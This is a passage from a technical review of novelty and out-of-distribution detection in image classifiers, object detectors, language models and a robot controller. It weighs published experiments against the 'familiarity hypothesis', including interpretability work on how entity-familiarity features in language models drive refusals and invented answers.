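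The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. One would expect the opposite, because detectors usually do worse as novel inputs become more like the training data. The table compares three scores, with red-ink values calculated from the published averages. "Corrected norm" is the feature norm as Park and colleagues modified it.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Charts in similar colours | Other charts |
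|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected norm | 0.756 | 0.485 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Max softmax | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

Purple ink marks lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink marks by 9, so a detector that misses them lets unreliable diagnoses through.

The ink result is less certain than it looks because only 22 photographs had red ink and no other colour. Anthony and colleagues repeated the test with 25 trained networks, which shows that the result does not depend on one network, but they tested all 25 on the same few photographs. The result does depend on which layer supplies the features. The researchers chose the best layer for each type of mark, and at some other layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

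### Changing only the colour

Photographs with red ink might differ from the others in some other way, such as the camera or the clinic. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally while keeping their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion.

The Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938 for the charts that turned black, and rose from 0.954 to 0.961 for those that turned the colour of the lesion. Differences between photographs can't easily explain these changes, so colour itself has an effect. But the effect is only one to three percentage points, compared with 13 for the ink.

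A second experiment changed the training images instead. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. They then added squares, each covering 1% of the image, at random positions. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 6.31% lower on average for the darkest squares than for the brightest. Next, they darkened the heart in all the X-rays and trained new networks. This time the AUROC was 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

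This is the best evidence that the effect depends on what the network has learned, because the squares were the same in both cases. But darkening the heart also changes the overall brightness of the training images. Darkening an equally large region that is irrelevant to the diagnosis would help separate the two explanations.

### High-variance directions

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to the scaling in the Mahalanobis score, which gives little weight to directions where training features vary a lot. If a mark's colour mainly shifts the features in these directions, the score changes little.

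To check this, they measured how well each direction separated marks of similar colours from the rest. Directions with more variance separated them better, but the moderate rank correlation of 0.47 leaves part of the effect unexplained. Discounting a large shift could make black ink as hard to detect as a mark that causes no shift, but it doesn't explain why red ink causes larger changes in the directions that do count.

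Anthony and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect. First, they randomly varied the colours of the training images. With strong variation, this narrowed the gap between red and other inks from about 15 percentage points to 10 for a nearest-neighbour score, but it widened the gap from 6 to 10 for another feature-based method. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

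The second was to find the five directions that best separated the colours and remove them from the features. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the new features are

$$z_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,z.$$

They chose the directions using the colour charts and tested them on ink, where the gap became notably smaller for several feature-based methods. So the method worked on a type of mark that wasn't used to choose the directions, but it still needed examples of foreign objects in different colours. Removing a direction mostly removes its contribution to the distance, so the improvement suggests these directions were adding noise, like the irrelevant ones Li and colleagues found.

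### Does the familiarity hypothesis predict the effect?

The familiarity hypothesis explains part of these results well. A colour chart beside a lesion leaves the lesion's familiar features in place, so scores based on logits should hardly change. Anthony and colleagues did not test the max logit itself, but max softmax had an AUROC below 0.58 for charts of either group. The Mahalanobis score, which could use earlier layers, detected most of the charts. So the network registers the charts, even though it has no use for them and they have little effect on its output.

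The hypothesis does not predict the effect of colour. If red ink activates features that normally respond to lesions, it should look more familiar than black ink and be harder to detect. A possible explanation consistent with the hypothesis is that red ink makes a benign lesion look partly malignant to the network, which has only two classes, and so lowers the top probability. Nobody has checked whether this happens.

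On real ink and charts, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points from similar to dissimilar colours for feature-based methods, and by 1.5 for confidence-based ones, which use the network's output or last hidden layer. This difference fits the separate explanation, since high-variance directions would affect distance scores most, but it may not be general. Many confidence-based methods were close to guessing on the charts, which left little room for a drop. On the recoloured charts, the published figures give an average drop of 3.7 points for feature-based methods and 4.2 for confidence-based ones. Max softmax also lost 13 points in a test with ink on metal nuts, although that test had only eight images of each colour.

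Other results suggest that the classifier's task is not the only cause. Deep SVDD and Foreign Patch Interpolation train separate networks on the skin photographs without using the diagnoses, and their AUROC still dropped by more than 10 points for dissimilar colours. No labels directed these networks to the lesion, but they saw many images dominated by skin and lesion colours. One method that reconstructs each image and measures the pixel error showed no drop in any of the three skin tests.

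Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by digitally removing the ink from a photograph, adding it back in red or black, and recording how the features change. If black ink barely changes the features, the network has few that respond to it. If black ink changes them as much as red does, but mostly in high-variance directions, Anthony and colleagues' explanation is right.

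## Can a detector be made to respond to novelty itself?

If a detector responded to novelty itself, its score would rise when something new appeared in a picture, even if every familiar feature stayed in place. Adding the potted plant beside the dog is a simple test, and the max logit fails it because its value barely changes. Several of the many methods proposed to improve novelty detection raise AUROC, but a higher AUROC can also come from measuring familiarity more accurately.

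### Larger models and broader training

Training on more classes gives a network finer features, as Dietterich and Guyer found with auxiliary classes. Large-scale pretraining extends this idea. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, from a small ResNet trained on ImageNet to the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled internet-scale data. Performance improved slowly with network size, and even the largest network still had an oracle error above 0.05 on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary scores always performed worse than the oracle, and irrelevant features explained much of the gap.

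A larger network is more likely to have a feature that responds to the plant, but that feature doesn't affect the max logit if its weights are zero. With this score, a larger network mostly measures familiarity better.

Li and colleagues also tested 54 networks with different designs and pretraining. Up to about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks were generally better at detecting novel classes. Above that level, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, although they were hardly more accurate than the next most accurate networks. The ImageNet-OOD pictures come from ImageNet-21K, so the pretraining had already included the supposedly novel classes.

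A concept can therefore be missing from the task's list of classes even though it appeared in the pretraining data. If a dog-and-car classifier is built on a broadly pretrained network, the pretraining data probably included many cats, and the network may have features that distinguish them from dogs. The data included no pictures of a species that biologists will discover next year. The network's features might still describe that species well, but we can't find out by testing on a benchmark of common objects.

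### Training on sample unknowns

Another approach, outlier exposure, shows the network examples of unknown inputs during training. The network learns to classify known images $x$ correctly and to give every class the same probability on outliers $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives equal probability to all classes, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Dhamija and colleagues had used much the same idea with handwritten letters. This training strengthens detection by familiarity because it teaches the network to respond weakly to anything outside the known classes.

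Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a collection of other small photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of novel images but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network's accuracy on known classes also fell by more than 10% under changed conditions, such as blur, fog or a different source of photographs. This may be because the network learned to be unsure about a wide range of inputs, including unusual pictures of dogs and trucks. The size of the drop may depend on the outliers and on $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5.

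Adding an "unknown" class to the classifier is a more fundamental change, because a feature can then count as positive evidence of novelty. Suppose the toy network gets a third class, "other", with a weight of 3 on the leaf feature and 0 on the rest. When the dog sits beside the plant and the leaf feature has a value of 4, the logit for "other" is 12, slightly more than the 11.7 for "dog", so the detector responds to the plant. But a teapot that activates none of the network's features would add nothing to the logit for "other".

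Li and colleagues found this limit in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network classified bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A network trained with an unknown class can thus detect things outside the known classes, but mainly when they resemble the unknown examples used in training. Choosing representative examples is hard for a system like a self-driving car, which may encounter a different kind of surprise each time.

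### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Ensembles measure disagreement among several networks, and Bayesian methods do something similar with a probability distribution over the parameters $\Theta$ of one network. In both cases, the total uncertainty about the label $Y$ has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{within each network}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

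$H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose one network gives "dog" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, with "car" as the only alternative. Their average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network has 0.47 bits of uncertainty by itself, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between them.

A cat may cause no disagreement in the ensemble. If every network relies on fur to separate dogs from cars, they will all confidently call the cat a dog, and more data from the known classes won't fix this.

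Dietterich and Guyer therefore argued that an ensemble must vary its representations, not just its final decisions. If one network relied on fur and another on the shape of the muzzle, the second would respond less strongly to the cat, and the two might disagree. This should catch more novel objects, but the signal would still come from a familiar feature that one of the networks failed to find. The ensemble would miss the plant beside the dog if every network found its usual dog features.

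### Estimating how probable an input is

Generative models seem to offer a more direct solution. They learn the distribution of the training images, $p(x)$, without class labels, so training encourages them to represent the background and other details that a classifier doesn't need. They should therefore assign low probability to a picture of an ordinary dog beside a strange plant.

The difficulty is that a low probability under the training data does not by itself mean that an input is likely to be novel. By Bayes' rule,

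$$p(\text{novel} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x)}.$$

A generative model trained on known images estimates only the denominator. The numerator depends on what novel inputs look like, and the model has not been trained on any.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single number $x$. Known values follow a bell curve centred at 0, and novel values follow one centred at 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The best possible detector uses the ratio of the two densities,

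$$\log \frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} = 2x - 2,$$

so it should treat larger values as more novel. Its AUROC is about 0.92. A perfect model of the known data instead flags values far from 0 in either direction. A known value of −2 looks just as surprising as a novel value of 2, and the AUROC is only about 0.86.

Moving the model's centre from 0 to −1 makes it describe the known data less accurately, but low values no longer look so surprising, and the AUROC rises to almost 0.92. In this example, the AUROC keeps improving as the centre moves farther left, even though the model fits the known data less and less well.

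Moving the centre to the left helps only because the novel values lie on the right. If they were centred at −2, the shifted model would have an AUROC of 0.5, while the accurate model would still reach 0.86. A worse density model can be a better detector when its errors happen to help separate novel inputs from known ones, but we can't choose such a model deliberately without knowing something about the novel inputs.

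The same conflict appears with images. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, the model behind the Mahalanobis score. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted known images less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. They also trained density models of different sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. Beyond a certain point, models that fitted the faces better were worse detectors.

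Part of the problem is that a density model also captures distinctions that don't matter to the user. Imagine a training set with equal numbers of dogs and cats, divided evenly among 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that learned how common each breed is would assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. These probabilities would be accurate but useless for detecting other animals.

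Some researchers use typicality instead of density. They ask whether an input resembles the bulk of the data, which can give a very different answer. If 384 independent features each follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, almost every feature vector has a length near 19.6. A vector of zeros has the highest density, but its length of 0 is extremely unusual. The average of its entries is also 0, but that is typical. The result depends on which property we measure, so we still have to decide what kind of novelty matters.

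Generative models can also generalize too well. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, that had been trained on ImageNet. They used its error in removing noise as the novelty score. This worked fairly well for iNaturalist but failed badly for close-up textures, which the model often reconstructed accurately despite never having trained on that collection. Textures may contain many of the same local patterns as ordinary photographs. If so, the model missed the new textures because their patterns were familiar, much as classifiers miss new objects that have familiar parts.

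### Novelty as added diversity

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take an approach that sounds closer to detecting novelty itself. They measure how much a new image would add to the diversity of the training images. The method first scales each feature vector to unit length, giving $h$. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ training images, it then computes

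$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i h_i^\top, \qquad \text{VS}(\rho_c) = \frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}(\rho_c^2)}.$$

The Vendi Score, VS, is roughly the number of different kinds of image in the class. Nine images with identical features have a score of 1. If we add a tenth whose features have nothing in common with theirs, the score rises to 1.22. The novelty of an image with respect to the class is the resulting change in the logarithm:

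$$\Delta_c(x) = \log \text{VS}(\rho_c') - \log \text{VS}(\rho_c),$$

where $\rho_c'$ includes the new image. Pasarkar and Dieng combine these values for the classes that the network considers most likely. They can also subtract a similar score for the training set as a whole.

Despite its name, the class score is closely related to familiarity. When we work out the effect of adding an image, the only quantity that depends on that image is

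$$h^\top \rho_c h = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h^\top h_i)^2,$$

its average squared similarity to the training images of the class. The less similar it is, the more diversity it adds. Pasarkar and Dieng simplify this further by comparing the image only with the main direction of each class.

In the toy network, the squared similarity to an ordinary dog is 0.53 for the dog covered in leaves and 0.50 for a dog without a visible snout. The leaves increase the novelty score about as much as a missing snout does, so this score, like the Mahalanobis score with unit-length features, doesn't distinguish something new from something missing.

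Averaged over three ImageNet networks and five collections of novel images, the method's AUROC was 0.885, compared with 0.868 for the best of eleven other methods. It also worked with only 1% of the training images. But on the classes most similar to ImageNet's, the AUROC was 0.752, and the detector accepted 76% of the novel images as known at the usual threshold. Novel classes close to the known ones are therefore still hard to detect when novelty is scored in terms of diversity.

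### Finding objects without naming them

Dietterich and Guyer suggested learning a detector of generic "interesting image content". If it finds something in a region where few learned features are active, the region may contain a novel object. This separates the question of whether anything is there from the question of whether it is familiar, while the max logit combines the two.

Suppose the toy detector also gives each region an objectness score from 0 to 1, which estimates whether the region contains an object. It flags regions with objectness above 0.5 and a max logit below 5.

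| Region | Objectness | Max logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 12 | accepted, correctly |
| Plant beside the dog | 0.9 | 0.7 | flagged, correctly |
| Patch of grass | 0.1 | 0.2 | ignored, correctly |
| Cat | 0.9 | 10 | accepted: a missed novelty |
| Half-hidden dog | 0.7 | 2 | flagged: a false novelty |

The detector now flags the plant beside the dog without flagging the grass. It still makes the other two errors, because it judges each object by the same familiar features. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a detector trained on horses may classify an unfamiliar zebra as a horse.

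The idea also requires objectness to work for objects the system has never seen. Standard detectors often ignore such objects, as Montoya and colleagues explained. In *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify* (2021), Kim, Lin and colleagues blamed the step that classifies each region as object or background, and removed it. Their network instead predicts how well a region is centred on an object ($c$) and how closely a box fits the object ($b$), and calculates the objectness score as $\sqrt{c \cdot b}$.

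Kim and colleagues trained their network on 20 classes from COCO and tested it on the other 60. With 100 boxes per picture, its average recall was 32.7%, against 25.5% for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. (Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how well the box must fit.) Adding a classifier to both stages of the new network lowered its recall to 26.5%. When they stopped Faster R-CNN from treating objects of the 60 unseen classes as background, its recall rose only to 28.7%, so mislabelled background explains only part of the difference.

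Researchers disagree about how general such a network can be. *Open World Object Detection* (2024), a survey, states that learning objectness without a classifier introduces no bias from known categories. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) argues that the network is still implicitly biased because it learns only from known objects. This argument seems right in principle, since a network trained on compact objects might not recognise a long cable as an object.

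The bias can be small if the training objects are varied enough. *What leads to generalization of object proposals?* (2020) found that visual diversity in the training classes was crucial for generalization. In *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation* (2021), a detector trained on a large-vocabulary collection without its rare classes had an average recall of 39.3% on those classes, compared with 41.1% for one trained on them too. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) reports better results from also teaching a network what regions without objects look like.

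These experiments test whether a network can find new objects, but not whether it can tell that they are new. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, come closer to the full proposal. They use SAM 2, a model that outlines whatever part of an image a user points to, to find the road. If $\ell_i$ is the model's road logit at pixel $i$, the novelty score is

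$$s_i = 1 - \sigma(\ell_i),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1. The score is high wherever a pixel doesn't look like road. A separate model then estimates depth, and the method discards candidate regions that are level with the surrounding road. This removes many manhole covers, shadows and painted lines.

On RoadObstacle, a test with objects lying on roads, the method reached an average precision of 51.3%, compared with 30.7% for the next best method tested. The depth check didn't affect this figure, which comes entirely from the road score. The check did help when Varghese and colleagues evaluated the detection of whole obstacles instead of pixels. It raised a combined score that penalizes missed obstacles and false alarms from 23.0% to 33.7% on one set of videos, but by less than one point on Lost & Found.

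The road score itself measures missing familiarity, with the road as the only known class. Depth gives some independent evidence that an object is present, but the method never checks whether the object is new, so it would presumably flag an ordinary car as well. That may be acceptable for avoiding collisions, but it doesn't solve novelty detection. The method also depends on the search area being known in advance. On RoadAnomaly, where unusual objects can appear anywhere, its average precision was only 14.6%, while the best method in the comparison reached 54.3%.

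*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) instead compares how well each region matches free road with how well it matches sample obstacles. This estimates the ratio that Bayes' rule requires, but only for obstacles that resemble the samples.

### Comparing an image with other concepts

Vision-language models such as CLIP can compare a picture with any word, not just the names of the known classes. A detector can therefore add a long list of other words and ask whether one of them fits better. If $s_i$ is the similarity between the picture and label $i$, a simple score for familiarity is

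$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{known}} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i \in \text{known}} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j \in \text{other}} e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog". With $\tau = 0.01$, and ignoring all other labels, $S$ is about 0.007. The detector rejects the cat because it found positive evidence of something outside the known classes. Fur and a snout no longer have to be missing.

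*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) compares several methods for deciding whether objects in a photograph are novel. The table gives the AUROC for CLIP with only the known labels (MCM), CLIP with additional outlier labels (OLE), and the paper's own method.

| Known classes | Source of novel objects | MCM | OLE | SAM3-O2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.975 |
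| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.946 |
| Driving scenes | COCO | 0.558 | 0.781 | 0.985 |
| Driving scenes | OpenImages | 0.571 | 0.854 | 0.984 |

OLE did better than MCM in all four tests, which suggests that other concepts help, although the two methods differ in more than their labels. SAM3-O2D2 did better still without outlier labels. An ordinary detector first finds each object and predicts its class. The method then gives that class to SAM 3, a model that outlines objects matching a text prompt. If the detector has labelled an elephant as a cow, SAM 3 searches for a cow, and if it finds none in that place, the method flags the object as novel.

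This is still detection by familiarity, but SAM 3 represents what a cow looks like much better than a detector trained on a few classes does. Its training images probably included many elephants too, which would have pushed it to learn how they differ from cows. The method also checks only objects that the first detector has found. Depending on the test, that detector reported no objects in 37% to 76% of the pictures with novel objects.

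These models can also outline an object successfully but give it the wrong name. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports that SAM 3 did this for some classes of object. For such classes, a detector that relies on names could flag a known object as novel or accept a novel one as known.

A large vocabulary is most useful for concepts that are missing from the task's list but were in the model's training data. An object that matches every label equally badly gets a low score. With 2 known labels and 998 others, $S$ would be 0.002. The detector would flag the object, but only because no known label stood out, so it would still be responding to a lack of familiarity. A newly discovered animal that looked more like a dog than anything else on the list would get a high score, and the detector would accept it.

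Even among concepts in the vocabulary, familiarity affects the result. *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026) notes that CLIP tends to be more confident about familiar labels than novel ones, and attributes this to how often the concepts appeared in pretraining. Its system therefore treats low-confidence regions as candidates for novel classes.

The benchmarks in the table can't separate the two kinds of novelty, because COCO and OpenImages mostly show everyday things that were very likely in large models' training data. A fairer test of concepts that are new to a model would use objects that first appeared after its training data were collected, such as new products or newly described species.

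## Does the same pattern appear in language models and robots?

Dietterich and Guyer developed the familiarity hypothesis to explain image classifiers. Researchers have since described similar behaviour in language models and a robot controller. They were studying wrong labels, invented answers and failed tasks rather than testing the hypothesis, so the similarities below do not confirm it.

### A text classifier

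Text classifiers are the closest counterpart to image classifiers because the same scores apply to both. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on sentence pairs from the Multi-NLI dataset. It labels each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its labels were correct 96.3% of the time.

Li and colleagues then gave it pairs from SNLI, a collection of image captions, and QNLI, a collection based on questions about Wikipedia. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the Multi-NLI pairs. Four logit-based scores, including the max logit, accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of the SNLI pairs. Random guessing would accept 95%, so these scores were useless for SNLI. For QNLI, the main text gives a figure above 92%, but the detailed results show 83% to 88%.

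If the hypothesis holds for text, BART accepted these sentences because they contain patterns it had learned from Multi-NLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so it tests known classes under changed conditions. Accepting an SNLI caption is not a mistake if BART labels it correctly. QNLI is closer to a novel class because it has a different task, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Li and colleagues measured only the scores, so we don't know which features produced them.

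### Features for known and unknown names

A chatbot has a similar problem when asked about a person or film it has no facts about. It can refuse to answer or make something up (hallucinate). *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked inside language models for features that separate unfamiliar names from familiar ones.

They asked two of Google's open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, like the one that Oh and colleagues trained for images, to break the model's activations at the end of each name into separate features. These features come from the middle and later layers of the network, unlike the last-layer features of an image classifier.

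For each feature $j$, let $f_j^{\text{known}}$ and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ be the shares of known and unknown names that activate it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features with a large difference,

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

and for features with a large difference in the opposite direction. To find general ones, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of name. The best features lay in the middle layers. One responded to known names of all four kinds and another to unknown names. The unknown-name feature was active for "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but not for LeBron James.

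They also tested the models on 283 songs released after the training data ended, a kind of test that image benchmarks usually lack. The table shows how often each feature was active, including in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Known-name feature | Unknown-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

Across a large collection of web pages, the unknown-name feature's activity had almost no correlation with how probable each word fragment was. The highest correlation in the three models was 0.047. This suggests that the feature doesn't simply respond to improbable text, even though strange names are hard to predict.

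So a network can have a feature that activates on unfamiliar input, which we would not expect on the broad reading of the familiarity hypothesis. Language models may develop such a feature because their training text is full of obscure names. An image classifier trained only on dogs and cars has no comparable experience of unfamiliar animals.

### Do these features cause refusals?

Ferrando and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations. If $x$ is the activation vector at the end of a name and $d$ is the direction of a feature, they replaced $x$ with

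$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse almost every time, and it also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. When they instead altered the weights so that no layer could write to this direction, refusals fell sharply.

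The known-name direction had less effect, reducing refusals slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. The changes to the activations were large, around twice the length of the activation vector in the Gemma models, so they may have pushed the network into states that never occur naturally.

The features seem to act partly through attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Certain attention heads in the later layers collect facts from the end of a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less, even to a known name. In Gemma 2 9B, however, only one of ten comparisons showed the top unknown-name feature lowering attention significantly more than a random feature.

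The autoencoders were trained on the base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a distinction the model had already learned.

### Refusal by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, recognition can control refusal. Researchers asked the model which sport "Michael Batkin" plays and traced how it produced its reply, which was that it could find no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that are active in any conversation with a user helped activate this group, so refusal was the default, and features for unfamiliar names added to it.

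When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". In a toy version, one "can't answer" feature starts at 5 for every question. Recognizing the name subtracts from it, and the model refuses if the result is above zero.

| Name in the question | Recognition | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
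| Invented person | 0 | 5 | refuses, correctly |
| Famous athlete | 9 | −4 | answers, correctly |
| Researcher whose papers the model can't recall | 6 | −1 | invents a paper |

The last row corresponds to a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image classification paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. This resembles the toy image detector that accepted a cat because of its fur and snout, since a familiar name doesn't show that the model has the requested fact.

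To test the account further, the researchers activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the traced features are only part of the mechanism.

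In Dietterich and Guyer's terms, the unfamiliar-name features behave like absence features because they seem to be active for any name unless recognition suppresses them. A strong response to an unfamiliar name can therefore still measure missing familiarity, and the same may be true of the features in Gemma 2. One could test this by suppressing the known-name features on a familiar name and checking whether the unknown-name feature becomes active by itself.

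Chatbots are only partly comparable to image classifiers, because developers train chatbots to refuse. The network that Kang and colleagues trained with an option to abstain is a closer match.

### Recognition without refusal

Later work shows that a model can have a familiarity signal and still never refuse. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier used the model's activations at the end of each question, before the model answered, to separate real names from invented ones. Its AUROC was between 0.859 and 0.934 for the largest model in each family. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.786, so spelling could explain some of the result but not all.

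Of these four large models, only Gemma-4-12B refused to answer. The other three each answered all 1,600 questions, although their activations differed between real and invented names. Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity. It refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% for cities.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma along the difference between its average activations for known and unknown athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. The first change was about 39% as long as the activation vector and the second about 13%. Both were far smaller than the changes in the 2024 experiments, but Brzezinka applied them at every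 position in the text. Random changes of the same size produced broken text and no refusals.

This is good evidence that the direction can control refusal in this model, but each group had only 42 athletes, and Brzezinka calculated the direction from those same athletes. The direction could also contain correlated information, such as fame or the form of a name.

Models differ in other tests too. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a group of models that always produce a confident biography, while others often refuse when a name is obscure. The type of question also matters. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about invented subjects, such as which constellation contains a made-up star. The models invented answers more often for relations in which roughly the same linear map leads from any subject to its answer,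 with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. For such relations, a model may be able to produce a plausible answer from the relation with little information about the subject.

### Is refusal really the default?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different order of events in ten open models. Their questions included some with no definite answer and others for which the necessary text was missing. They compared the highest logit among words that could begin an answer, $\mathcal{C}$, with the highest among words that could begin a refusal, $\mathcal{A}$:

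$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x).$$

When $\Delta$ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time. On average, $\Delta$ was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced $\Delta$ through the layers. Even when a model ended up refusing, the early and middle layers pushed it towards an answer, and the push towards refusal came only after about 80% of the layers. Refusal in these models therefore looks like a late correction to a default of answering. Making the refusal-promoting parts up to three times stronger cut the share of unanswerable questions that models tried to answer from 30% to 20%, but even making them 1,000 times stronger did not eliminate these errors.

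The two results may be compatible. The evidence for the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a few prompts about names, whereas Nguyen and colleagues studied other models and mostly other reasons for not answering. A refusal feature could also be active for every question but too weak to make the model refuse.

Their other result is closer to the work on images. $\Delta$ is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, much as a logit is a sum of contributions from features. A small classifier given the main contributions separately predicted whether a question was answerable with an average AUROC of 0.864, 8.2 percentage points higher than $\Delta$ alone. Summing the contributions therefore discarded useful information, as it seems to have done in the image networks that Rabinowitz and colleagues tested. Like the oracles for images, though, this classifier needed labelled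 examples of what it had to detect.

### A robot that stops making progress

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to estimate the fraction of a task remaining, which is $1 - t/T$ at step $t$ of a task lasting $T$ steps. On normal runs, the probe explained 95% of the variation in this fraction.

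In unfamiliar conditions, the estimate tended to stop falling. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore compared the estimate $\tau_{\text{pred}}$ with the value expected from the average duration $\bar T$ of the task:

$$V(t) = \tau_{\text{pred}} - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar T}\right).$$

Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps, so 0.4 of it should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 0.7 remains, $V$ is 0.3, and the detector raises an alarm if $V$ exceeds the threshold.

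They tested the detector in simulation on six tasks, such as placing fruit on a plate. Partway through a run, they added noise, blur, a colour shift or black patches to the camera images. The table compares the AUROC of the progress detector with that of SAFE-MLP, which also trains on examples of unfamiliar conditions. "Each decision" means each time the robot planned its next movements.

| Test | Progress detector | SAFE-MLP |
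|---|---|---|
| New kinds of image change, each decision | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| New kinds of image change, whole run | 0.960 | 0.894 |
| New tasks, each decision | 0.833 | 0.935 |
| New tasks, whole run | 0.851 | 0.917 |

The progress detector did better than SAFE-MLP when the kind of image change was new to SAFE-MLP, but worse when the task was new to both. Its scores for single decisions ranged from 0.994 for blur to 0.750 for colour shifts, with 0.802 for black patches. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that black patches and colour shifts leave enough of the scene visible for the robot to keep making plausible movements.

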